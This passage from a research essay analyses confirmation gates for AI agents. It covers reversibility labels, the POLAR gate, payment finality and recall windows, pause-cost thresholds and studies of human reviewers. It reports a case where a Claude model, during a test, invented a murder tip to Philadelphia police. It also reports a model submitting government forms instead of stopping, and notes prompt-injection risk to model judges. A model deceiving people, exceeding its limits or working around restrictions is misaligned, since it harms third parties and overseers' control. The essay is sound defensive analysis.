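Waghmare and Sufi also drafted a registry of 536 tools on 20 servers. They could compare its labels with the tools' own hints for 481 tools, and 118 differed. For 61 of these, the difference would change the outcome at a gate that stops the agent at R2 or above. If the gate used the hints instead of the registry, it would let through 20 tools it would otherwise stop, and stop 41 it would otherwise let through. The choice of record therefore affects when the agent must pause, but the registry could be wrong in either group.

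### Checking the labels

The registry's accuracy is uncertain. Sufi reviewed 150 of its entries with help from an AI system and rated 148. The ratings matched the registry in 75 cases, were higher in 67 and lower in six. The review was not independent, because Sufi is a co-author and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. At least one AI suggestion was plainly wrong, rating a browser search tool as having no effect although the tool could write its results to a file.

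The review confirmed most labels at the two ends of the scale (28 of 34 for R0 and 30 of 34 for R4), but only one of 31 R1 labels and five of 18 R2 labels. Some of the disagreement was over scope, such as whether a notification sent with a change counts as an outsider seeing it. Still, R1 and R2 would let an agent pay without asking, so a payment gate depends most on the labels with the least agreement. Sufi left two tools unrated because there was too little evidence of how they worked. Both came from Stripe, a payments company, and one sets up a recipient while the other converts currency.

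Waghmare and Sufi next tested a gate on 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which included attacks. Their "session guard" uses the classes and also tracks what the agent has done. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. They compared it with a simple rule that requires confirmation before every call that changes something.

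| Rule | Attack actions it would have stopped to ask about | Prompts in 1,209 runs without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every change | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The guard's result looks better than it is. Attacks succeeded in 47 runs, but the researchers could link the success to a particular action in only 29. The guard caught 11 more than the simple rule only because it treated fetching a web page as a possible leak. It caught 18, the same as the simple rule, when page fetches were treated as ordinary reading.

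For payments and bookings, the guard and the simple rule did equally well. Each would have stopped all six identifiable attacks in the banking tasks and prompted eight times in the 16 legitimate banking runs. Their prompt counts were also identical in the airline, retail and telecom tasks.

The classes therefore did not reduce the approval burden, as Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge. This is probably because the guard required approval for every action at R2 or above, which includes nearly any change to a bank account or a booking. Their scheme allows R2 actions within an approved budget, which might mean fewer prompts, but this test had no budget. The test also could not show whether a person would have refused the bad actions, or how much harm refusing them would have prevented.

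### When undoing an edit destroys later work

An undo command can also do damage. In one experiment, a program edited a file for an agent, someone else edited a different paragraph, and the program then undid the first edit by restoring a saved copy. The copy was exact, but restoring it erased the other person's work in all four versions of the test file. A method that merged the changes removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, this method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

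Git, which programmers use to save successive versions of their work, had a similar problem. Its command for going back one version undoes the latest one. If a colleague had saved a newer version since the agent's mistake, the command removed the colleague's version from the end of the project's history and left the agent's in place.

In a database test, the agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo command deleted the table along with the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so the recovery would have passed a check that only compared the two states.

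These tests were small and used artificial files with one change at a time. Waghmare and Sufi did not test undo options that expire. Payment systems avoid the same problem through settlement finality, which protects later payments by making settled payments impossible to undo.

The same action can be recoverable in one setting and not in another. In tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A draft in a richer editor was lost in all three. Yet the registry has a single label, R3, for closing a tab.

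### POLAR's search for a way back

*POLAR* describes a gate that checks for a way to undo an action before the agent takes it. A person first records how each tool's effect can be reversed, using five kinds of entry.

| Tier | What the entry states | Score |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool exactly reverses this one | w |
| T2 | The change is reversible while a condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
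| T3 | Another tool partly makes up for it, at a known loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | The action uses up something for good | 0 |
| T5 | The action has an outside effect, such as sending an email | 0 |

Here w is the writer's confidence in the entry, up to 1. When the agent proposes one or more changes, the program works backward from the last, searching for a step that would reverse each one. The score of this sequence of steps is the lowest score among them. The program refuses the proposal if that score is below 0.80 or if it can't find a reversing step for every change.

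Suppose an airline agent tries to add a bag, which scores 0.99, and change a flight. If the entry for the flight change has a w of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1, the change scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81. The pair takes the lower score, 0.81, and passes. If the agent also tries to send an email, the score falls to 0 and the program refuses all three actions.

Judging a sequence by its weakest step makes sense, because reversing two changes out of three does not restore the booking. But this ignores how losses add up, so ten flight changes at 0.81 each would pass if one would. The program totals the losses only to choose between sequences that have already passed.

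The program never runs the reverse steps in advance, so a high score is a prediction that they will work. A recall of an instant transfer would be hard to record because it returns either most of the money or none of it, depending on the payee. Tier T3 can record the size of a loss but not the chance that someone refuses.

### What POLAR's test measured

The researchers tried the program on *τ²-Bench* (2025), in which agents handle customer-service tasks for a simulated airline, retailer and telecom company. They tested six models with each company, for 18 combinations, and attempted 150 runs of each. The gate raised the average task score in eight combinations. Four of these were airline combinations with weaker models, where the score rose by 0.11 to 0.18. The strongest airline agent's score fell from 0.660 to 0.541, and one retail agent's fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

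They also tested a language-model judge, separate from *POLAR*'s one-word judge, that made two calls to GPT-4o-mini for each proposed change and could see the conversation so far. POLAR's gate scored higher than this judge in all six airline combinations, but the judge scored higher in ten of the 12 retail and telecom combinations. Across all 18, the judge beat having no gate in nine and POLAR's gate did so in eight. A third gate, based on a register of compensating actions, scored higher than POLAR's on the airline tasks with the two strongest models.

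POLAR's airline gains may have little to do with its search. In a separate test, the researchers allowed only T1 entries, and the airline's list had none, so the program refused almost every change. It still raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Weak agents may make so many changes they shouldn't that a gate helps by blocking nearly every change.

In the retail tasks, the gate most often blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, because their entries listed an outside effect. A return is how a customer undoes a purchase, so the gate was blocking the remedy for earlier mistakes. The retailer's rules in *τ²-Bench* require the agent to list the details and get an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change. The gate in the main test did not check for that "yes", so it could block a return that the customer had just confirmed.

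The experiment therefore tests automatic refusal more than a confirmation gate. *POLAR* includes a version that asks the user, but reports no comparative results for that version because the surviving records conflict. The scores also do not measure prevented harm. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful or harmless, and an agent can lose points for failing to make a change the customer wanted.

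### A 24-hour cancellation rule

The simulated airline has a short recall window. Its rules, quoted in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), let a customer cancel a flight within 24 hours of booking it. After that, the customer can cancel only if they have a business-class ticket or insurance that covers the reason, or if the airline has cancelled the flight.

A T2 entry could express this rule, but *POLAR* never mentions a 24-hour condition. The paper's full list of entries is in a private archive, so outsiders cannot check whether the list includes such a condition. The published examples treat a baggage change as reversible under a condition and a flight change as compensable at the difference in price.

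Adding the rule as a T2 condition would not help much anyway. The program checks conditions when the agent makes the call, and a new booking is always less than 24 hours old, so the condition would always hold. A ticket the owner can cancel until tomorrow would score the same as one the owner can cancel for a year. To tell them apart, the record has to include the length of the window, and the gate has to compare it with how long the owner usually takes to notice a mistake.

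An action can also close the window for undoing an earlier one. At the simulated retailer, a customer can cancel a pending order, but can change the items in it only once. After that change, the agent can no longer change or cancel the order. Swapping a blue shirt for a red one therefore removes the customer's right to cancel, which is hard to guess from the tool's name, "modify items".

### Four classes for an agent that changes course

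*Revisable by Design* uses declared classes to repair work after the user changes the instructions halfway through a task. Its four classes closely resemble those of Waghmare and Sufi, but have no separate class for "hard to recover".

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action changes nothing in the world | Reading a file |
| Reversible | An exact opposite exists | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
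| Compensable | A further action makes the result acceptable | Booking a ticket, then cancelling it for a fee |
| Irreversible | Compensation is impossible or too expensive | A settled financial transaction |

The name of the first class, "idempotent", could lead developers to make a serious mistake. In MCP, an idempotent call is one the client can safely repeat. A payment protected against duplicates meets that definition because a second call does not pay again. The first call still sends the money, however, so a developer who copied MCP's hint into this scheme would wrongly label the payment as harmless.

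A settled transaction is also a poor example of its class, because a card payment can still be disputed after it settles. *Task-State Governance* has the same problem, but it uses its labels well by showing the user, before a rollback, which steps the software can restore and which it cannot.

The paper measures a task's flexibility by the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible, ρ. It concludes that at least (1 − ρ)n of an agent's n steps will be difficult or impossible to undo. If ρ is 0.75, that means at least five steps out of 20. The conclusion holds only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often. An agent that looks up invoices 19 times and pays once has taken one such step, whatever the value of ρ.

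In the main experiment, an agent planned events, arranged travel or published reports with simulated tools, and the user changed the instructions partway through. One method went back to just before the first consequential action that conflicted with the new instructions, and undid only the work from that point on. Its results scored 3.07 out of 5, and starting again from scratch scored 3.17, a difference small enough to be chance. It threw away an average of 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again. Every change of instructions contradicted an action that could be compensated for, so the experiment is weak evidence about mistakes that nobody can undo. For those, the paper suggests adding ways to compensate or postponing the irreversible step. Scheduling an invoice payment for its due date is an example of postponing.

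### A record for a SEPA instant transfer

A useful record for a SEPA instant transfer needs much more than a class. The entries below follow the 2025 rulebook and the payments law that applies alongside it.

| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Class | R3 | The record's author |
| Right to withdraw | None after the bank receives the order; for an agreed later date, until the end of the business day before | Payments law and the bank's terms |
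| Final after | About ten seconds | Rulebook |
| Way back for a duplicate or technical error | Recall, within 10 banking business days | Rulebook |
| Way back for fraud | Recall, within 13 months | Rulebook |
| Way back for a wrong account or amount | Request, within 13 months | Rulebook |
| Who can agree | The payee, or sometimes the payee's bank in a recall | Rulebook, national law and the payee's contract |
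| Time to answer | 15 banking business days | Rulebook |
| Attempts | One recall per transfer | Rulebook |
| Possible cost | A fee charged by the payee's bank | The payee's bank |
| Does the name match the account? | Checked again for each payment | Verification of payee |
| Version and review date | 2025 rulebook, with a date for the next check | The record's author |

A single "undo window" field would be misleading here because the longer window includes the weaker right, so the record needs a separate entry for each kind of error. The agent cannot know beforehand which error it might make, so the overall class has to be R3 to allow for a wrong account.

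A rule could lower the class to R1 for a payment scheduled far enough ahead. It would have to check the time as well as the date, because an agent could set up a Friday payment late on Thursday evening, when the owner's right to cancel has already ended. The rule should also require an explicit execution date, because a bank might treat a missing one as an instruction to pay now.

The bank's server could publish the record in MCP's `_meta` area, but the company running the agent would have to write software to read it. The company could instead keep its own copy of the record, since the European Payments Council publishes the rulebook. It would still need the bank's cut-off times and the result of the name check, which aren't in the rulebook.

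A copy can also go out of date. MCP's July revision requires servers to state how long clients may reuse a stored list of tools, but a freshly downloaded list can still contain last year's deadline. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, an action that counts as restorable only because the software saves a backup first goes back to its stricter class if the save fails. A payment record could work the same way, with any lowered class lapsing on the review date until someone checks the rules again.

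## What finality points tell a gate, and what they leave out

The seven kinds of transaction in the table differ more in who can reverse them than in how quickly they become final. The entries apply when the owner's agent has made an honest mistake, such as using the wrong account number or ordering too many of an item.

| Transaction | Last moment to withdraw alone | Legal finality | Recall window | Who must agree | Practical irreversibility |
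|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire (Fedwire) | Before the sender's bank executes the order | When the Fed credits the recipient's bank or sends it the order | No fixed period | The recipient's bank and the banks before it | When the recipient spends or moves the money |
| Instant transfer (SEPA) | Before the bank receives the order | Within about ten seconds | 13 months for a wrong account or amount, 10 banking business days for a duplicate | The payee, or sometimes the payee's bank for a duplicate | When the payee spends or moves the money |
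| Card purchase | Before the agent places the order | When the banks settle, usually a day or two later | 75 to 120 days for most disputes, but an agent's mistake is rarely a valid ground | The shop | When the shop's return period ends, or at once if the purchase is nonrefundable |
| Direct debit (SEPA, consumer) | End of the business day before the debit | When the banks settle, normally on the due date | Eight weeks, for any reason | Nobody | After eight weeks, or on signing if the contract is binding |
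| Share order | Before the order trades | Usually one or two days after the trade | In the US, 30 minutes, and only for a far-off price | The exchange | Price losses start at the trade, though a resale can limit them |
| Stablecoin payment (USDC on Ethereum) | Before the agent signs | Depends on the country; the network's own finality takes about 16 minutes | None | The recipient | When the recipient moves the tokens, possibly within seconds |
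| Shipment | For a buyer, before the supplier accepts; for a sender, often until delivery | No single point | Until delivery, or 14 days after it for EU consumers who bought online | The carrier before delivery, usually the seller afterwards | Costs rise at each stage; custom goods may be a loss once production starts |

Legal finality is the least useful column for placing a confirmation gate. Ranking transactions by time to finality would make the stablecoin payment, which is final after 16 minutes, look safer than the instant transfer, which is final after ten seconds, even though only the transfer has a procedure for requesting the money back. It would also rank a share order equal to a card purchase, although the share buyer bears any fall in the price from the moment of the trade.

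The columns on withdrawal and consent are more informative. If a direct debit is due next week, or a parcel left the owner's warehouse this morning, the agent can act first and notify the owner, who still has time to stop the debit or the parcel. With a wire, an instant transfer or a stablecoin payment, the gate has to come before the tool call. Among the payments, only the direct debit lets the owner take the money back after settlement without anyone else's consent.

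### The case for institutional points

The argument for building a gate on these rules has four premises:

1. Institutions publish the moments at which a sender loses control, so a developer can know them before the agent acts.
2. An outsider can check whether a gate applied them correctly.
3. They stay the same whatever the agent believes.
4. They have legal consequences, so banks, exchanges and carriers have reason to define them carefully.

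Therefore, where such a moment exists, a gate should use it to decide when the agent must stop and ask.

The first premise is largely true, but institutions publish only the rule, not the current state of a particular transaction, such as whether a bank has already executed a wire. Some deadlines, such as a port cut-off, come only from the company handling the transaction.

The second premise matters most after something has gone wrong. If a gate logs the payment method, the time and the version of the rules it used, an auditor can work out whether it should have stopped the payment. An auditor who asks a language model the same question again may get a different answer. *POLAR* computes a rule-based score with exact decimal arithmetic so that the verdict never varies between runs. But a repeatable score can still be wrong if the entries used to compute it are wrong.

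The third premise is the strongest. A hidden instruction on a web page may cause a model to treat a wire as refundable, but it cannot change the Uniform Commercial Code's rules on when a wire is final. To keep this advantage, the gate has to get the payment method from the bank's software rather than from the agent.

Under the fourth premise, an owner whose bank ignores a valid and timely cancellation has a claim against the bank. The owner generally has no claim against the bank or the recipient just because a model judge wrongly scored a wire as reversible.

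Together, the premises make finality rules good evidence of when the owner loses control. The premises do not show that pausing at that moment prevents losses, and most of the objections are to that claim.

### An IMF note on agents and irreversible payments

Davidovic and Tourpe make an argument close to the third premise in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note the International Monetary Fund published in April 2026. The note presents their views, not IMF policy. They think the main danger is letting adaptive systems make irreversible payments without proper controls, and they propose dividing the work into three layers.

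In the first layer, the agent would read the 5,000-euro invoice and propose a payment. In the second, ordinary software would check the proposal against fixed rules, such as the owner's signed mandate, a spending limit and sanctions lists. If the proposal failed, the software would reject it or send it back to the agent. In the third, the payment system would settle any proposal that passed, without changing or reinterpreting it. A confirmation gate fits naturally into the second layer.

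Developers can make a language model's output more predictable, but Davidovic and Tourpe do not think this is enough. Even then, nobody could guarantee that the model would reach the same decision again, or legally interpret its decision as the application of a rule. They conclude that agents should not directly execute irreversible transactions without structural safeguards, and that a person should approve high-risk or high-value transactions.

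Davidovic and Tourpe also favour "kill switches" that can interrupt an agent before legal finality, because errors may be impossible to reverse afterwards. Trading firms have long used such switches, but in their case a regulated firm controls the system and is responsible for it. An agent that works across several platforms may have no single operator with that control and responsibility. A badly designed switch could also let an attacker halt legitimate payments. Davidovic and Tourpe therefore prefer graduated responses, which for the invoice agent might mean lowering its spending limit before blocking it.

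Their idea of irreversibility is too broad to determine by itself where a gate belongs. They list card networks, instant payments and real-time gross settlement together as systems with guaranteed legal finality, so a designer who took this list literally would treat a card purchase like a wire. They also include distributed ledgers, although their own table of risks describes ledgers whose settlement has no statutory recognition, which could expose users and intermediaries to reversals or losses in an insolvency.

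The note is more useful on the drawbacks of human approval. Suppose an agent is ready to pay 2 million euros at ten, but the person who must approve the payment is in meetings until three. A recipient that needed the money for its own payments may have to borrow for five hours. Davidovic and Tourpe, citing the Bank of England, warn that such delays can increase liquidity risk and make hedging less effective. They add that people cannot be the only safeguard when many failures happen at once or within a very short time.

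Singapore's framework for agentic AI advises organisations to limit agents' access to tools and data and to define significant checkpoints that need human approval. Organisations still have to choose those checkpoints, and the moment when they lose the right to withdraw is a reasonable candidate.

### Rules written for somebody else

Finality rules can help protect a payer, even though their purpose is to protect recipients and the financial system. For example, an owner can learn from the finality rule for wires that there will be no time to cancel one.

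The objection is stronger against recall windows, because a long window for one problem may be useless for another. For example, the long deadlines for card disputes do not help an owner whose agent ordered the wrong size. Setting a gate therefore requires matching the window to the mistakes the agent is likely to make, which takes more work than copying a number of days.

Some rules, such as the eight-week refund on direct debits and the EU's 14-day right to withdraw from online purchases, protect payers who have changed their minds. These rules are the best reasons to relax a gate, because the payer can undo an agent's honest mistake without proving fraud.

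### Losses before and after finality

A loss can also occur before finality, as it did at Knight Capital, or become permanent only long after finality, as with a card payment that the cardholder can still dispute.

This is a good argument against pausing at settlement, but a gate can instead pause the agent before the last moment to withdraw. A share order can be withdrawn until the trade, when the owner's exposure begins. The order for lamps with the shop's logo can be withdrawn until the supplier accepts it, which happens before the factory starts work. A pause before either point is early enough to prevent the loss.

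The reply works less well when many small transactions add up. Davidovic and Tourpe list high-speed execution as a separate risk because an error can spread through many payments before anyone intervenes. If an agent signs its owner up for 200 subscriptions in a minute, the owner can take back the 200 debits but may still be bound by the 200 contracts. A finality rule applied to each debit separately would not detect this problem, so the gate also needs a limit on the total.

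### Seventy-two days in Philadelphia

A recall window helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the window closes. An incident in July 2026 shows how long that can take. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test that required it to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model came across a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form.

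The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description. The website contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The website's records showed that the tip had gone to spam, so it never reached the centre that vets such information. The police still called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

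If the mistake had been a payment or a purchase and the owner had taken just as long to notice, most of the useful remedies would have expired.

| Remedy | Time limit | Still available after 72 days? |
|---|---|---|
| US review of a clearly erroneous trade | 30 minutes | No |
| ACH reversal | Five banking days after settlement | No |
| SEPA recall of a duplicate | 10 banking business days | No |
| EU withdrawal from an online purchase | 14 days after delivery | Only if delivery was recent |
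| SEPA direct debit refund without a reason | Eight weeks | No |
| Visa dispute over fraud | 120 days | Yes |
| SEPA request after a wrong account number | 13 months | Yes, but the payee can refuse |
| SEPA refund of an unauthorised direct debit | 13 months | Yes |

The remaining remedies in the table either require the payee's consent or cover only payments that the owner never authorised. After an honest mistake, the owner therefore can't use any of these remedies without the payee's consent, except for a late delivery.

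The nine days between discovery and notification would have mattered as well, since they far exceed the 24 hours allowed for an ACH reversal.

Seventy-two days is probably too pessimistic for a payment, because an unpaid supplier will eventually complain, whereas nobody was expecting the tip and so nobody could miss it. But if an agent pays the wrong account on the day an invoice arrives and the supplier allows 30 days, the supplier has no reason to complain until the second month. A supplier who has been paid twice may not complain at all.

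How often the owner checks the account gives a better estimate of how many mistakes will be caught before the window closes. Suppose an owner checks the bank statement every 30 days and spots every mistake then. If mistakes are equally likely on any day, the owner will catch 14 out of 30 (47%) within a 14-day window and 23% within a seven-day window. The owner will catch all of them within an eight-week window, so extending it to 13 months would add nothing for this owner.

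### Actions without a finality rule

The Philadelphia case also shows a limit of finality points that the owner could not fix by changing habits. Neither payments law nor any settlement rulebook determines when a tip to the police becomes final, and the same is true of most of what agents do, such as sending emails, changing files, editing web pages and filling in forms. Of the 536 tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry, 203 have some effect outside the agent, and the registry labels 115 of those, or 57%, as irreversible. These include tools for files, code and databases, which settlement law does not cover.

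Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny reports that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A gate built only from finality rules would have had the same gap. It could have stopped a purchase on a random web page but let the false tip through.

Anthropic could later tell the police that the tip was false, but a detective who had read it would still remember it. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) groups the incident under submitting a sensitive form when the model should not have, and says that the cases Anthropic found had minimal real-world impact. In this case that was mostly luck, since the spam filter was not meant to catch AI models.

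Declared records can cover such actions in principle. Waghmare and Sufi class deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if someone can later delete the message. Under their suggested policy, a person would have had to authorise the tip. But if the agent submits a form by clicking a button, the click tool's record is the same whether the form sends a murder tip or searches for opening hours. A language-model judge that reads the page is more likely to detect the difference.

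*L3M* (2026), a software framework for agents, offers another way to handle tools that no institution has written rules for. It determines how reversible each tool's effects are from the kinds of effect the tool can have. A tool's author may declare the effects less reversible than that, but not more, and the framework will not start if any tool exceeds this limit. *L3M* also notes that restoring the agent's own state does not recall what has already reached the outside world.

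*L3M* does not require review of every irreversible action. It puts web requests in a relatively mild category because each permission names the sites the agent may reach. Such a list would have blocked the police website, but it would also have prevented a test on randomly chosen pages. A more practical restriction would have let the agent read any page but send information only to approved sites.

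The software has to enforce the restriction, because a well-chosen boundary is of little use if the agent can cross it. Fortune reports that in a separate incident an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour it found to "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it cannot otherwise complete its task.

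These gaps don't make finality rules less reliable for payments, but a designer must not assume that an action is reversible just because no finality rule covers it.

### The three approaches compared

Finality rules, learned estimates and declared records fail in different places, and the best choice depends partly on which failures the owner can detect.

| | Institutional points | Learned estimates | Declared records |
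|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Payments, securities and some shipments | Any action the model can observe | Any action somebody has described |
| Accuracy | High on legal rights, but no information on whether a recipient will cooperate | High on clear cases, much lower on ambiguous ones | Depends on the writer and on the detail of the entry |
| Upkeep | Follow rule changes and each provider's terms | Retest whenever the model changes | Review whenever a tool or its setting changes |
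| Auditability | An outsider can compare the decision with the rulebook | An outsider can read the input and verdict, but the reason may be unclear | An outsider can read the entry, though the evidence for it may be thin |
| Failure when wrong | The gate misjudges every transaction under the outdated or misread rule | Errors are scattered, and attackers may provoke them | The gate repeats the error on every matching call |

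The approaches overlap because a declared record can contain a finality rule, as the entry for a SEPA instant transfer does. They differ in where their content comes from. Members of a payments body will complain if a deadline is wrong, while a developer's label for "close tab" may go unchecked for years.

An error in a record does more damage than a typical error by a judge, but it is easier to find. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 wires a year and its record wrongly lists wires as something the owner can cancel for a day. The gate will let all 1,000 through without pausing the agent, while a judge that is wrong 4% of the time would let through about 40. A reviewer who knows the rules could spot the record's error from a single wire, but would have to check 74 of the judge's verdicts at random to have a 95% chance of finding a mistake.

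That calculation holds only if the judge's mistakes are random. If a thief finds wording that makes the judge classify a wire as refundable, the thief can use it on every invoice, and the 4% average no longer describes the risk.

Neither *POLAR* nor Waghmare and Sufi compared finality rules with a model's estimates, so their results don't show which approach would prevent more loss from mistaken payments.

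The one-word judge in *POLAR* would also be a weak baseline in such a test. Its prompt covers whether a call "cannot be undone or compensated after execution", but not who would have to agree to a reversal, how long the owner would have or what it would cost. A judge could reasonably classify a wire as reversible because the recipient might return the money, or as irreversible because the recipient might not.

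A fair test would use real mistakes with known outcomes, such as the recall requests in a bank's files. For each gate, it would count the losses the owner would have had a chance to prevent and the prompts added to legitimate payments. Waghmare and Sufi want live trials that measure harm, approval burden and whether the agent still finishes its work. Both gates would also need the same information. If only the rule-based gate had data showing that a payment was a wire, the result would mostly reflect the value of knowing the payment method.

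## Designing a gate from finality and recall data

A confirmation gate should pause an agent when the pause is expected to prevent more loss than the interruption causes. Recall rules affect how much loss a pause prevents, but so do the amount at stake, how soon the owner notices a mistake, and how carefully people read prompts.

### When a pause is worth its cost

Suppose an agent makes a wrong payment without asking, and the owner stands to lose L. With probability D, the owner notices while a recall is still possible and attempts one, spending k in fees and time. The recall then succeeds with probability R. The expected loss from a wrong payment is therefore L(1 − DR) + Dk.

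A pause prevents this loss only if the payment is wrong, which has probability p, and the reviewer catches the error, which has probability h. If a pause costs c, the gate should ask when

h × p × [L(1 − DR) + Dk] > c.

Solving for L gives the amount above which a pause is worthwhile:

L > [c / (hp) − Dk] / (1 − DR).

The values below are illustrative, not measurements.

| Symbol | Meaning | Instant transfer | Card purchase |
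|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the payment is wrong | 1% | 1% |
| h | Share of errors a reviewer catches | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| c | Cost of a pause | 2 euros | 2 euros |
| D | Chance that the owner notices in time | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| R | Chance that a timely recall succeeds | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| k | Cost of a recall | 20 euros | 20 euros |
| Threshold | Pause if L is above this | About 359 euros | About 1,126 euros |

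With 1,000 euros at stake, pausing an instant transfer saves an expected 0.006 × (900 + 10) = 5.46 euros, which is more than the 2 euros it costs. Pausing a card purchase saves only 0.006 × (280 + 18) = 1.79 euros, so the agent should go ahead. The threshold depends on the payment method, but with either method the gate should pause a 5,000-euro invoice and let a 30-euro shirt through.

L can be much less than the price. The shop that ordered 900 surplus lamps paid 18,000 euros for them but would lose 4,500 if it could resell them.

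An R of 0.8 suits a card purchase from a shop that accepts returns. For a nonrefundable flight, R is close to zero, so the owner has no reason to spend k on a dispute. The threshold is then about 333 euros, which is lower than the threshold for the instant transfer.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a simpler rule that an agent should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − c/L. This is the same formula with a perfect reviewer and no recalls. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) allows for a reviewer who is sometimes wrong, but its threshold has no term for getting the money back.

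The agent should not supply its own estimate of p. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting loan approvals, and the models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and test condition. Newer models may judge their accuracy better, but it is safer to estimate p from a record of the agent's past mistakes.

That record should cover the whole task. If an agent takes ten steps to pay an invoice and each step is 99% reliable, the chance that at least one step fails is 9.6%. The threshold for an instant transfer then falls to about 28 euros.

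Checking partway through can catch such errors earlier. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that chooses checkpoints to minimise the user's total time. In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, it cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. But the model assumes the agent can redo any wrong step. An agent that makes payments also needs a check before the money leaves, even if checking at another point would be quicker.

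### When the chance of recovery is uncertain

Banks publish little about how recalls end, so R will often be a guess. How much this matters depends on D.

| Chance that a recall succeeds (R) | Threshold if the owner notices half of errors | Threshold if the owner notices 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 359 euros | 385 euros |
| 0.5 | 431 euros | 573 euros |
| 0.8 | 539 euros | 1,126 euros |
| 0.95 | 616 euros | 2,175 euros |

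An owner who misses half of all mistakes gains little from a generous recall rule. Suppose a company has requested ten recalls of instant transfers and three succeeded. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, but the threshold would only range from about 335 to 480 euros. A wrong estimate of p, the agent's error rate, changes the threshold much more. If the agent makes one mistake in 1,000 payments instead of one in 100, the threshold is about 3,693 euros.

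For an owner who notices nearly everything, small differences in R matter a great deal. Suppose R for a card purchase is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.95. The expected loss changes linearly with R, so the developer should use the average, 0.775, in the formula and get a threshold of about 1,042 euros. Averaging the thresholds for the two values would give 1,430 euros and let too many payments through.

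The same method works when an agent can make different kinds of mistake. If half of its likely card errors have an 80% chance of a refund and the other half have none, the average R is 0.4 and the threshold is 493 euros. A developer who considered only the first kind of error would set the threshold more than twice as high.

### How well people review agents

The illustrative h of 0.6 may be far too high. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands, and an h that low would raise the threshold for an instant transfer to about 1,623 euros. The agent could then spend more without asking when its reviewer is careless, because a prompt that nobody reads prevents few losses. Asking less often might make people read more carefully, so a developer should measure h again after changing the threshold.

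Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and such a check is far less burdensome than human review. It could run on every payment before the gate determines whether to involve the owner. However, it may catch fewer wrong account numbers, because they look like any other account number, while the commands in the test were obviously dangerous.

People also approve actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who reviewed every action approved 40% of these seven. When an automated reviewer handled the routine actions and referred the rest to people, they approved 46%.

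A third group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "never" for 16, which postponed most decisions until they were prompted. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Their rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but did not reliably save time once Yan counted setup time. The comparison between groups is imperfect because Yan later recruited extra people only for the third group. Participants in the study also weren't risking their own money.

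Web pages can mislead the reviewer as well as the agent. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied manipulative designs such as preselected boxes and buried terms. Twenty-two people did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. They avoided the manipulation more often with the agent than alone in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two.

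| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Forced disclosure of data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the individual percentages are rough. But the five tasks with the lowest scores under oversight were the same five on which Operator, tested alone, had stopped to ask the user. The agent asked at good moments, but people often answered wrongly.

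Participants tended to look only at what the agent had selected. Some never saw the alternatives on the page, and several found it tiring to follow the agent's written plan and its actions at the same time. Tang and colleagues warn that confirmations without evidence become "blind approvals". A shop might make its refund terms hard to find, so a gate should find them and show them to the owner.

A second reviewer helps only if that person can see something the first one missed, as Citibank's three approvers showed.

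### What a prompt should show

Better prompts can raise h. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse agents' actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent has copied the raw invoice data into the file. The recipient and file name look fine, so the final request doesn't reveal the problem.

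| What the prompt showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
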